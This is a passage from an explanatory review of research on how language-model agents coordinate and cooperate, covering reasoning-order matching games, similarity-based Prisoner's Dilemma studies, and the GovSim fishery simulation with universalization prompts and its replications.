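By this definition, the two players who kept swapping events are both order 0, even though each makes a crude forecast. In every matched pair, one agent switches and the other stays, while in mismatched pairs both switch or both stay.

Mu and colleagues ran the agents on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated each pairing 30 times. The matrix game lasted 15 rounds and always began from a miss, so the most an agent could earn was 75 points. In one version, agents saw only the partner's last move, and in the other they saw how often the partner had chosen each option.

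The other three tasks measure how many steps a pair needs. In two grid tasks, each agent walks to its own target without blocking the other, and the second grid is so narrow that one agent has to step away from its target to let the other pass. In Overcooked, a cooking video game, the agents prepare and deliver an onion soup in a symmetric kitchen. Pairs that failed received the maximum of 30 steps on the grids and 100 in Overcooked. The table averages the results with each agent as player 1.

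| Orders | Matrix game, last move (points) | Matrix game, counts (points) | Grid 1 (steps) | Grid 2 (steps) | Overcooked (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 and 0 (mismatched)** | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| **0 and 2 (mismatched)** | 0 | 19 | 29 | 30 | 97 |
| **1 and 1 (mismatched)** | 0 | 0 | 23 | 30 | 96 |
| **2 and 2 (mismatched)** | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 84 |
| **0 and 1 (matched)** | 75 | 75 | 6 | 8 | 44 |
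| **1 and 2 (matched)** | 75 | 75 | 6 | 8 | 50 |

The switching rules predict the scores of 0 and 75 in the first column. When agents saw counts instead, some mismatched pairs succeeded by accident. Switching back and forth evened out the counts, and with neither option favored, the model's randomness occasionally separated the two agents. The counts never evened out for two order-1 agents because neither agent switched.

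These results count against giving both agents the same predict-then-act prompt, because it is likely to produce the same order of reasoning in both, which is a mismatch. They are weaker evidence that depth of reasoning matters in itself. In the matrix game, an order-2 agent behaves exactly like an order-0 agent, and telling one agent to switch after a miss and the other to stay would earn 75 points without any reasoning about the partner.

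### An agent that estimates its partner's order

Mu and colleagues also built an adaptive agent that tries to work out its partner's order during play. In each round, it does the following:

1. It simulates three possible partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and notes the move that each would make.
2. It picks one of these three moves as its forecast, based on how accurate each simulated partner has been so far.
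3. It chooses the best reply to that forecast.
4. It observes the real partner's move and updates the accuracy records.

The researchers tried two ways of carrying out steps 2 and 4. With "follow the leader", the agent counts each simulated partner's errors and always uses the forecast of the one with the fewest. With "Hedge", it gives each simulated partner a weight, multiplies that weight by about 0.37 after every error, and picks a partner at random with probability proportional to its weight. If only the order-1 forecast is right in every round, the chance that the agent follows it rises from 33% to 58% after one round, 79% after two and 91% after three.

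Both versions did well with partners of a fixed order. In the matrix game, follow the leader scored 75 points with order-0 and order-2 partners and 70 with order-1 partners, which means it missed one round. Hedge scored between 70 and 73.

But two follow-the-leader agents scored 0 against each other. Both revised their estimates at the same time and in the same way, so they stayed in step, like the two players who spot the alternation together. Two Hedge agents scored 68 points when they saw the last move and 64 when they saw counts. Mu and colleagues attribute Hedge's higher scores to its greater capacity to explore, which comes from its random draws.

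Players who flip a coin after every miss and repeat their move after every match would average about 70 points, whether they met each other or any of the fixed-order agents. Estimating the partner's order in this game therefore earns at most 5 points more than flipping a coin, and has no advantage when both players do it. The adaptive agent may be more useful in tasks like Overcooked, which have no simple switching rule. When both agents approach the pot, an order-0 partner walks into the adaptive agent's way, while an order-1 partner waits. The adaptive agent infers the partner's order from this and either yields or goes ahead. In a wider Overcooked test with different kinds of partners, it averaged 48 or 49 steps, against 56 to 65 for fixed-order agents. An agent trained by reinforcement learning also averaged 49.

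According to Mu and colleagues, matching matters less when several moves would work and when agents choose less consistently. They tested this by adding a third option to the matrix game, so that two of the three options avoid whatever the partner chooses, and by raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. Mismatched pairs that saw the last move scored between 41 and 66 points, while matched pairs scored between 47 and 74. Choosing at random would earn 50. The matched pair of orders 1 and 2 scored lower than the mismatched pair of orders 0 and 2. Because the researchers changed the options and the temperature together, the test can't show which change made the difference.

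### Copies of one model

Agents that run on the same model are likely to share habits as well as an order of reasoning, which helps in some games but not in others. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies of a model tended to choose the same option. This raised their joint payoff in games that reward matching, but they also tended to match in games that reward choosing different options. Some models had the same problem in the Battle of the Sexes, where one player has to accept the less attractive role.

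Predicting an identical partner doesn't help an agent choose between two equally obvious targets, because the simulated partner will be just as undecided. *Theory of Scene* (2026) says that such a prediction "returns the predictor's own ambiguity". Agents that relied on these predictions went to different targets even when they had to go to the same one.

Telling agents about the resemblance doesn't help either. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) added to the prompt that the partner was an identical instance of the same model in a different role. Coordination got worse, even though an agent with a stable idea of the natural convention could have used this information to coordinate perfectly.

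### Groups that guess a number together

In larger groups, agents have more partners to predict and usually know less about each of them. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Riedl had groups of ten agents guess whole numbers from 0 to 50 that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and didn't know the size of the group or anyone else's guess. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

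Ten identical agents will usually fail to make their guesses add up to a target. Suppose the target is 84. If everyone guesses 8, the total of 80 is too low, so everyone moves up to 9, and the total of 90 is too high. They will alternate between 8 and 9 forever, although six guesses of 8 and four of 9 would add up to 84. Groups of people solve this task reliably by settling into different roles.

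Riedl compared three prompts:

- **Plain:** the rules and the advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
- **Persona:** the same text, with a different invented character for each agent, such as a quantum computing engineer from Serbia.
- **Persona and theory of mind:** the persona prompt, with an added instruction to think through what others might guess, consider their roles and adjust to complement them.

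The last prompt asks for a forecast and also recommends that agents behave differently from one another, but only "as a secondary approach", after the midpoint rule.

With GPT-4.1 and 200 groups per prompt, the share of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Riedl then repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt.

| Groups that found the target | Plain | Persona | Persona and theory of mind |
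|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Most of the improvement came from the personas. Adding the instruction to think about others lowered the success rate in three of the four models and raised it by 2 percentage points in the fourth. With 100 groups per prompt, chance could plausibly explain a difference of less than about 14 points between two rates near 60%, so the drops for Gemini and Qwen3 may not be real. But nothing in the table suggests that the instruction helps groups succeed.

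The particular personas in a group made no difference, so personas probably helped by making the agents different from each other. This explanation also fits preliminary tests with GPT-4.1, in which raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%, while each additional group member lowered them by about 8%.

The instruction did change how the groups worked, which was Riedl's main interest. One measure was how well the current guesses of any three agents predicted the group's next error. It was close to zero with the plain and persona prompts and clearly positive with the instruction to think about others, which Riedl interprets as a shift from disorder to stable coordination. Agents also kept to distinct roles more often. With Gemini, the share of groups with lasting differences between agents was 64% with the plain prompt, 77% with personas, and 86% with the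 added instruction.

A third measure, synergy, is the information about the group's future that two agents' guesses provide together but not separately. In the main test, fewer groups showed synergy with the added instruction (18%) than with personas alone (44%), but in a stricter test only groups with the instruction showed it. In a further analysis, the instruction raised success through synergy by an estimated 3 percentage points or so, though the uncertainty interval for that estimate just reached zero. Groups can evidently become more orderly by these measures without finding the number more often.

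Thinking about the other players also caused a new failure, in which Qwen3, which Riedl classes as a reasoning model, sometimes never stopped reasoning. It reasoned that the others' guesses might have changed, tried to infer them, failed, and started over. Some of its reasoning ended in "I think we must assume others are constant", which returns the agent to order 0. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat the last guess after reconsidering more than once.

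### Coordinating without a history

In a game played only once, there are no past moves to predict from. People often coordinate anyway by choosing an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on 28 questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions were to pick any answer, guess what another participant would pick, or coordinate with that participant.

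When told simply to pick an option, models matched each other more often than people did. Their lead shrank under the other two instructions, and people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions. People therefore seem to gain more from thinking about the partner, while models match largely because they share habits. More reasoning didn't help GPT-oss-120B, which often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on a randomly ordered list. Asking models for the most salient option also had little effect, but asking for the one most culturally relevant to humans brought them up to human performance or beyond, perhaps because it specified what kind of prominence to look for.

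In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) varied what the players knew about each other. In one of their ten scenarios, a tailor and a surgeon have to choose the same word from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". If each knows the other's profession, the sensible choice is "stitches". If only the tailor knows, it is "scalpel", because the surgeon can't take the tailor's profession into account. If neither knows, it is "bicycle", the only word unrelated to either profession.

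Fourteen models played against copies of themselves with three prompts: answer directly, think step by step, or think about what the other player knows and will do. When only one player knew the other's profession, most models reached the expected word in 20% to 30% of games. When neither knew, nearly all models failed with the first two prompts, but most succeeded in 10% to 30% of games with the third. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was close to perfect in the other conditions, needed the third prompt when neither player knew.

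When prompted, weaker models did reason about the other player, but often incoherently. For example, they assumed the partner knew things it had not been told. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B consistently avoided this. Each rate for a single model comes from ten games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the reasoning, so its lead may be somewhat exaggerated.

### When a player's own choice is a clue

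Similarity between players causes trouble when they need to act differently, but it could help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both do well if both cooperate. The usual argument for defecting is that it earns more however likely the partner is to cooperate. This assumes that the likelihood is the same whichever move the player makes. But if the partner reasons almost exactly as the player does, the player's choice is evidence of what the partner will choose.

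Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the player with probability s and otherwise defects. With the payoffs that Akata and colleagues used, cooperating earns 8s points on average. Defecting always earns 5, because the partner defects too, so cooperating is better when s is above 62.5%. When s is 100%, the player is in effect comparing what would happen if everyone made the same choice.

Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning because a player's choice is good evidence of the partner's move, but causal decision theorists reject it because the choice doesn't cause that move.

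In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models to maximize their own points in a single round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 3 and its partner nothing. The prompt described the other agent's decision-making as X% similar to the model's own, with X between 0 and 100. With these payoffs, the same calculation favours cooperation when X is above 50.

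When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The table shows the results when the prompt did mention it, based on ten answers per model at each level.

| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B** | from 0% to 100%, with a sharp jump |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20** | from 0% to 100%, more gradually |
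| **Qwen 3.5 27B** | from 0% to 100% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | up to 70% at 80% similarity, then back down to 0% |
| **GPT 5.4 mini** | 0% throughout |
| **GPT-4o** | a mixture at every level, rising slowly |

The six models in the first three rows all reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. Their written reasoning was mostly about earning more points for themselves and hardly ever about the total for both players, so they seem to have cooperated because they concluded cooperating would earn them more.

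GPT 5.4 mini reasoned that defecting is better whichever move the partner makes, and that a similar partner would reach the same conclusion. At 80% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes calculated that cooperation would earn 1.6 points and defection 1.4, assuming that a partner who differs would make the opposite move. But at 100%, it concluded that two identical reasoners would both defect.

Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the prompt described the similarity score as a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls. Such scores mostly had little effect on DeepSeek and Gemma, but at 100% DeepSeek cooperated in about 25% of cases and Gemma in about 67%. Cooperation also depended on wording. When the researchers expressed the same information as a percentage of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude never cooperated.

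Cooperation was much harder to obtain with more than one partner. In a public goods game, three players each decided whether to contribute one point to a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally, so everyone would end up with 1.5 points if all contributed and 1 point if nobody did. Gemini still cooperated at high rates when similarity was 60% or higher. DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated in at most 42% of cases, with Gemma cooperating only at 100% similarity, and Claude never cooperated.

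Kundu and colleagues point out that with 50% similarity to each partner, both partners follow the player's lead only 25% of the time. But the player needs only one of them to follow to break even. A player who contributes gives up 1 point, gets 0.5 back from its own contribution, and gains another 0.5 for each partner who contributes. If s is the similarity to each partner, the expected gain is s − 0.5, so the threshold is still 50%, as in the two-player game. A higher threshold therefore can't explain the models' reluctance, which more likely comes from how they reason about several partners at once.

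## Universalization prompts in the GovSim commons simulation

An agent that shares a resource with four others has four partners to predict, and each may be trying to predict it too. A universalization prompt avoids this problem by having the agent consider what would happen if everyone acted as it does. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests such a prompt in GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), where five copies of a language model harvest from one shared stock. Most of the models preserved the stock for longer with the prompt. But the prompt also included the sustainable harvest limit, so the gains can't all count as evidence for moral reasoning.

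### A month at the lake

In GovSim's main scenario, the agents are five fishermen called John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. Their lake starts with 100 tons of fish, which is also the most it can hold. Each month goes like this:

1. Each agent receives the rules, its notes from earlier months and the current stock. It reasons step by step in writing and then names a catch between 0 and 100 tons.
2. The program carries out all five catches at once, so no agent knows the others' choices in advance. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program shares out the fish at random, ton by ton.
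3. A mayor announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
4. Each agent writes down anything from the discussion that it wants to remember.
5. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

A run ends when the stock falls below 5 tons, or after 12 months. The rules mention "many months" without giving a number, so the agents can't reason backward from the last month. Unlike Akata and colleagues' standard prompt, the rules also give each agent a goal, which is to earn as much as possible in the long run. An agent that helps empty the lake in the first month fails to meet that goal.

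Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic with different stories. In one, shepherds decide how many flocks to send to a common pasture. In the other, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of a river.

### How much the group can take

The sustainability threshold is the most a group can harvest in a month without leaving a smaller stock the next month. Let h be the stock at the start of the month and H the group's total catch. The fish left over double, so the stock stays at least as large if:

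2(h − H) ≥ h, which means H ≤ h/2

The threshold is therefore half the stock. With 100 tons in the lake, the group can take 50 tons, or 10 tons each. The remaining 50 double to 100, and the group can do the same again. Over 12 months, each agent catches 120 tons.

If each agent takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and the run is over, so each ends up with 20 tons instead of 120. A much smaller excess also empties the lake within a few months. If each agent takes 11 tons every month, the stock falls from 100 tons to 90, then to 70, then to 30, and in the fourth month the agents take everything that is left. Each has then caught about 39 tons.

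Piatti and colleagues used two measures of how long the stock lasted. Survival time is the number of months before the stock collapses, and survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12 months. They also recorded each agent's total gain and the group's efficiency, which is its total catch as a share of the 600 tons it could take by harvesting 50 tons every month. A group that empties the lake in the first month has an efficiency of 16.7%.

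### Most models emptied the lake at once

The researchers ran each of 16 models from 2023 and 2024 five times in each of the three scenarios. In 30 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, every run collapsed in the first month. Only five models had any run that lasted the full year. GPT-4o did best, with 8 surviving runs out of 15, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7, GPT-4-turbo with 6, Qwen-110B with 3 and the original GPT-4 with 1.

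The scenario's story greatly affected the results, although the arithmetic was the same. GPT-4-turbo preserved the fishery in all five runs but the pasture in none. Claude 3 Opus preserved the pasture in four of five runs, but its agents playing factory owners ruined the river in the first month every time.

Agents can also survive while catching less than they sustainably could. GPT-4o's fishermen lasted all 12 months in every run but caught only 71 tons each, or about 6 per month. They left about 70 tons in the lake each month, although 50 would have been enough to refill it, so they could have caught the other 20 without reducing future catches.

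### "What if everybody did that?"

Piatti and colleagues took the idea of universalization from moral philosophy. Kant's categorical imperative, which he set out in 1785, requires people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. In the twentieth century, R. M. Hare and Marcus Singer defended related tests, and rule utilitarians judge actions by the consequences of general rules.

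GovSim researcher Max Kleiman-Weiner had already worked on psychological evidence that ordinary people also reason this way. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied what they call threshold problems, in which an action is harmless if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. In their main example, one person can use a powerful new fishing hook to catch more fish without harming anyone, but the fishery collapses if many people use it.

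Taken literally, "what if everybody did that?" would make it wrong to be a dentist, because a society of dentists would starve. Levine and colleagues therefore propose that people imagine everyone feeling *free* to do the action. Most people don't want to be dentists even though they are free to, so dentistry passes the test. For the hook, the answer depends on n, the number of people who would use it if they felt free to. The researchers' formula for the chance that someone judges the action acceptable is:

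P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

U(0) is the group's total welfare if nobody uses the hook, and U(n) is its total welfare if all n interested people do. τ sets how strongly the difference between the two affects the judgment, and β sets how inclined the person is to disapprove when they are equal. If a lake can support seven hooks, using one is fine when three people want to, but wrong for even the first person when ten want to.

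In one study, participants read about wrong actions and chose which explanations of why each was wrong they found convincing. For threshold problems, 77% of responses endorsed "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad", while 32% endorsed unfairness and 20% endorsed harm to someone. In further studies, the researchers varied the number of interested people, and the universalization formula fit participants' judgments better than its rivals did. According to MIT News, children as young as four can reason in this way.

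Participants in these further studies also knew that the other interested people would not use the hook. Their objections to one person using it must therefore have come from something other than a prediction of what others would do.

### What a forecaster would catch

GovSim illustrates the difference between predicting and universalizing. Suppose the lake is full and John wants to catch as much as he can without shrinking the stock. If he expects the others to shrink it anyway, he takes whatever is left. The table compares John, who uses his forecast selfishly, with an agent that takes the amount it would want everyone to take.

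| Expected catch of the other four | Forecaster's catch | Lake next month | Universalizer's catch | Lake next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5 tons each** | 30 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| **10 tons each** | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| **20 tons each** | 20 | 0 (collapse) | 10 | 20 |

The universalizer takes 10 tons whatever it expects the others to do. If they take 5 each, it gives up 20 tons without benefiting anyone, because the lake will be full next month either way. If they take 20 each, it gives up 10 tons to keep some fish in the lake, but the others will catch them all the following month. Universalizing is most useful when the others do it too, because then nobody has to guess what anyone else will take.

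The forecaster in the table looks only one month ahead and ignores how the other agents will respond. The mayor will tell them about its 30-ton catch, and they may then take more themselves. A forecaster that accounted for this might also settle on 10 tons, but it would need to predict how four other agents react to its catch.

Universalizing favours conservation only if the agent cares enough about the future. A ton of fish left in the lake becomes two tons next month, as long as the stock is below its limit. If a ton next month is worth less than half as much as a ton now, the best plan for everyone is to empty the lake immediately. GovSim excludes this case by giving agents the goal of earning as much as possible in the long run.

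A learning algorithm can follow the same principle without modeling its partners. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) adapts Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, to search for what the economist John Roemer calls a Kantian equilibrium, the action that each player would want all of them to take. Each agent estimates the value of an action only for the case where everyone takes it, such as everyone catching 10 tons when the lake is full. It updates an estimate only when all the agents happen to make the same choice, so it never learns what it could gain by taking advantage of the others.

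Agents of this kind cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where ordinary Q-learners defected. They also sustained the GovSim fishery, with equal catches, in groups of up to 200. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their method is vulnerable to defection. The agents ignore what others do by design, so they can't respond when another agent takes too much.

### One sentence in the agents' memory

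Piatti and colleagues used a much simpler prompt with language models, adding a sentence to each agent's memory. In the fishery, it reads, "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month," where F is the sustainability threshold.

It matters whether F is the group's total or each agent's share. The efficiency formula treats the threshold as a total, which would make F 50 when the lake is full. The sentence would then be true but useless, because five agents could each take 20 tons, stay below 50, and empty the lake. The published prompts for the other two scenarios use the number 10, which is each agent's share when the stock is full. The fishery results also suggest that F is the share, because GPT-4-turbo's agents caught exactly 120 tons each in every run with the sentence, as they would by taking 10 tons every month.

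So in the first month, the agents probably read that the lake would shrink if everyone took more than 10 tons. A person who asks "what if everybody did that?" has to choose an action, imagine everyone doing it, and judge the outcome. Here the researchers had already done all three, and they gave the agents the conclusion along with the exact limit. The sentence contains no instruction to stay within that limit, but an agent with a long-run goal can easily treat the limit as a quota.

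Two controls would separate the effect of the universalization principle from the effect of the numerical limit. One would ask agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do, without giving a limit. The other would state the limit without mentioning what everyone does. Piatti and colleagues tested neither, but Silverio (2026) later found in *Reproducibility Study* that prompts with explicit numbers worked better than abstract ethical ones.

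### The gains by model

On average, the universalization sentence increased survival time by 4 months, each agent's gain by 29 units (tons of fish, in the fishery) and efficiency by 24 percentage points. These averages leave out GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o in the fishery, which had already survived the full 12 months without it. Including them would lower the average survival gain only from 4.2 months to 4.0. The researchers did not test Claude 3 Opus with the sentence because of cost.

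The table gives the average survival time in months, first without the sentence and then with it. The appendix calls the second model "GPT-4", but the model's baseline figures are those of GPT-4-turbo.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 12 → 12 | 6.6 → 12 | 9.2 → 12 |
| **GPT-4-turbo** | 12 → 12 | 2.0 → 10.4 | 5.8 → 12 |
| **Qwen-110B** | 6.6 → 12 | 3.2 → 12 | 3.6 → 12 |
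| **Llama 3 70B** | 1.0 → 12 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12 |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | 1.0 → 12 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.8 | 1.0 → 8.2 |
| **Qwen-72B** | 3.4 → 10.6 | 1.0 → 4.2 | 1.0 → 1.8 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 1.0 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.6 | 1.0 → 2.6 |
| **Claude 3 Sonnet** | 2.0 → 6.6 | 1.0 → 6.6 | 1.0 → 2.8 |
| **Mixtral 8x7B** | 1.0 → 12 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 1.0 → 4.5 | 1.0 → 4.0 | 1.0 → 3.0 |
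| **Mistral 7B** | 1.0 → 4.4 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| **Llama 2 7B** | 1.0 → 2.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| **Llama 2 13B** | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |

Survival time never fell with the universalization sentence, and it rose in 32 of the 40 combinations of model and scenario that could improve. Only GPT-4o and Qwen-110B survived every run in all three scenarios. The average gain was about 6 months in the fishery, 4 in the pasture and 3 in the pollution scenario, so testing only the fishery would overstate the sentence's overall effect.

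The results behind this average also varied widely by model and scenario. Llama 3 70B went from immediate collapse to full survival in two scenarios but didn't improve in the third. The smallest models gained little or nothing, perhaps because they could not use the number the prompt gave them.

The sentence changed GPT-4o's behaviour even in the fishery, where there was no collapse to prevent. Its agents' average gain rose from 71 to 117 tons because they caught nearly 10 tons a month instead of 6. Knowing how much they could safely take would have led cautious agents to catch more, whereas a moral appeal to think of the community would not obviously have done so.

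### Knowing the limit and acting on it

Piatti and colleagues suggest that models fail in GovSim because they can't mentally simulate the long-term effects of greed. They gave each model four skill tests of 150 problems per scenario and compared the scores with survival time using R², the share of the variation in survival time that a test's scores account for.

| Skill test | What the model has to do | R² with survival time |
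|---|---|---|
| **Simulation dynamics** | calculate next month's stock if each agent takes a given amount | 0.69 |
| **Sustainable action** | choose its own catch, without discussion | 0.92 |
| **Threshold, with assumption** | calculate the most each agent can take, when told that all take the same | 0.76 |
| **Threshold, "beliefs"** | answer the same question without being told that all take the same | 0.82 |

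The sustainable-action test has the strongest correlation, but it is almost identical to the first month of the simulation. A model that overfishes in the test will usually overfish in the game, so the correlation doesn't explain why it overfishes. Larger and newer models also tend to be better at arithmetic, planning and following instructions, any of which could account for the correlations.

Only the "beliefs" test seems relevant to prediction. Piatti and colleagues conclude from it that models which form beliefs about other agents survive longer. But the problems contain no information about how the others behave, and the wording "each fisherman" already suggests an equal split, so a model can answer correctly by dividing half the stock by five. The test therefore measures whether a model makes a sensible assumption without help, rather than whether it can predict what a partner will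 do.

Individual scores are more informative than the correlations. Llama 3 70B calculated the threshold correctly in 97% to 100% of problems when told that everyone took the same amount. Yet it chose a sustainable amount in at most 4% of problems, and its lake, pasture and river all collapsed in the first month. Like GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes, it could work out the information it needed when asked but didn't use it when choosing a move. With the threshold in its memory, it preserved the lake and the river for the full year.

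Claude 3 Haiku, by contrast, calculated the threshold correctly in only 9% of the fishery problems and none of the pasture problems, but with the universalization sentence in its prompt it survived for 12 and 10.4 months in these scenarios, respectively. It could follow a limit that it could rarely calculate itself. The GovSim sentence can also supply an answer that a model like Haiku lacks, whereas SCoT can only elicit a forecast that the model can already make.

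Agents sometimes exhausted the resource even when the prompt gave them a correct limit. Llama 3 70B calculated the pasture's threshold with 97% accuracy and received it in the prompt, but its agents still destroyed the pasture in the first month of every run. The pasture version of the universalization sentence is clumsier than the fishery version because it gives both a number of flocks and the hectares of grass they eat, but the results can't show whether the wording caused the collapse.

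### What the group chat contributes

The agents can also find a limit by talking. In one discussion, John pointed out that the group had taken 49 tons and was "cutting it close", and Kate proposed a collective limit of 40. Piatti and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to classify the messages. It labeled 54% as negotiation, 45% as sharing information, and only 1% as making excuses or punishing others.

To measure how much these discussions helped, the researchers removed them for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. Over-usage, meant to be the share of catches above the sustainable amount, rose by 22 percentage points. The researchers conclude that communication is essential for sustainable cooperation.

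Survival times do not support such a strong conclusion, because removing discussion shortened them by only about one month on average, which could easily be due to chance. In the fishery, every model survived at least as long without discussion as with it, and Qwen-110B lasted 10.2 months instead of 6.6. The losses were concentrated in a few cases, such as GPT-4o in the pollution scenario, which fell from 9.2 months to 2.4, and Claude 3 Opus in the pasture, from 10.2 to 2.3.

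The over-usage figures look unreliable. When a run ends in the first month, the five agents have made five catches, so the share above the limit must be a multiple of 20%. But Claude 3 Haiku's figure for the fishery is 35.71% in every run, or 5 out of 14. The calculation seems to have counted nine other events as well. If these were steps in the discussion, the over-usage figure would rise when the chat was removed, even if the agents caught the same amounts.

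Discussion also can't explain the largest gains from the universalization sentence, because agents make their first catch before their first group chat. Without the sentence, models such as Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku emptied the lake in the first month, so the sentence must have changed what each agent decided on its own. Later in the year, it may also have given the group a number to agree on. Piatti and colleagues didn't test the sentence with the chat removed, which would have separated these effects.

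### A greedy newcomer

In another experiment, four agents had three months to establish a way of sharing before a fifth joined them. The newcomer's prompt described it as interested only in making money, indifferent to whether any fish were left and willing to break the rules. The survival rate was 33.3%, compared with GPT-4o's baseline of 53.3%.

This drop is three runs out of 15, and it depends on the scenario. All five fishery runs survived with the newcomer, while all the pasture and pollution runs collapsed. Any agent can ask for the whole stock, so four careful fishermen can't protect the lake by limiting their own catches. The newcomer in the fishery must have held back, possibly because the others persuaded it to.

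The newcomer can't have caused all the collapses either. The five pollution runs lasted 3.4 months on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Since each run lasted a whole number of months, these figures are possible only if at least two runs lasted 3 months or less, so at least two must have ended before the newcomer arrived. The four original agents also had a new instruction to care about their village, which makes the comparison with the baseline less direct.

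Piatti and colleagues ran this experiment without the universalization sentence, so it doesn't show how agents with the sentence would treat a newcomer. They would probably struggle. Suppose the newcomer takes 30 tons a month from a full lake, while the other four always take their equal share of the current threshold. In the first month the four take 10 tons each, and the stock regrows to 60. In the second they take 6 tons each, and the stock regrows to only 12, which is too little for the newcomer to take another 30.

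Four agents that predicted the newcomer's catch could instead take 5 tons each, bringing the total to exactly 50. The lake would stay full as long as the newcomer took no more than 30 tons. But the newcomer would catch six times as much as each of the others, and by catching less to accommodate it, they would be rewarding it for taking more than its share.

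## Replications of the universalization result: principle, number, model and wording

The universalization sentence in GovSim also states the sustainable limit, so the results from Piatti and colleagues can't show whether the moral idea or the number helped. Three teams have since repeated the experiment, and two of them also tried other prompts that help separate the idea from the number.

### Four prompts

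A clean test would need four versions of the prompt. The wordings in this table are illustrations for a full lake with five agents.

| | No limit stated | Limit stated |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing about everyone acting alike** | *Neither:* only the rules and the history | *Number only:* the lake will shrink if the group catches more than 50 tons |
| **Everyone acting alike** | *Principle only:* consider what would happen if everyone fished as you do | *Both:* the lake will shrink if everyone catches more than 10 tons |

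If agents did as well with the number alone as with both the number and the principle, the principle would add nothing. If they did as well with the principle alone, they could evidently work out the limit for themselves. They might also need both, the principle as a reason for restraint and the number as the limit. Survival time is a poor measure for this comparison because it is capped at 12 months. If the number alone keeps the lake going all year, adding the principle can't increase survival time, so researchers would also have to compare the catches.

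A number-only prompt is hard to write without including some universalization. Telling an agent that its safe limit is 10 tons assumes that the other four will take the same amount, even if the prompt doesn't mention them. Giving the group's total of 50 tons avoids this assumption, but the agent then has to decide its own share.

Piatti and colleagues compared prompts that contained both the universalization principle and a number with prompts that contained neither, but didn't test either element alone. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. Silverio and colleagues compared prompts containing numbers with abstract ethical prompts, and van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, varied how abstractly the prompt expressed the principle.

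Some later researchers think a fair test should leave out the universalization sentence because it helps the agents. *Theory of Scene* calls it a "hint" and removes it from GovSim, along with the group chat. The paper says the sentence describes what would happen if every agent took as much as this agent is about to take. A prompt like that would give only the principle, but the actual sentence states the limit.

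### Repeating the fishery

Curvo and colleagues had about 70 hours of computing time, so they tested only the fishery, with three runs per model for each prompt. They used eight of the original models and added DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen models. The table gives the averages without and with the universalization sentence.

| Model | Survival time (months) | Catch per agent (tons) |
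|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4-turbo** | 12 → 12 | 120 → 120 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 12 → 12 | 119 → 120 |
| **GPT-4o** | 12 → 12 | 71 → 116 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 1 → 12 | 20 → 120 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 1 → 12 | 29 → 89 |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 2 → 12 | 23 → 74 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 2 → 12 | 23 → 66 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 1 → 7.7 | 26 → 61 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 1 → 6.7 | 27 → 51 |
| **Qwen2.5-0.5B** | 1.3 → 2.3 | 25 → 26 |
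| **Llama 2 7B** | 1 → 1 | 30 → 20 |
| **Llama 2 13B** | 1 → 1 | 33 → 20 |

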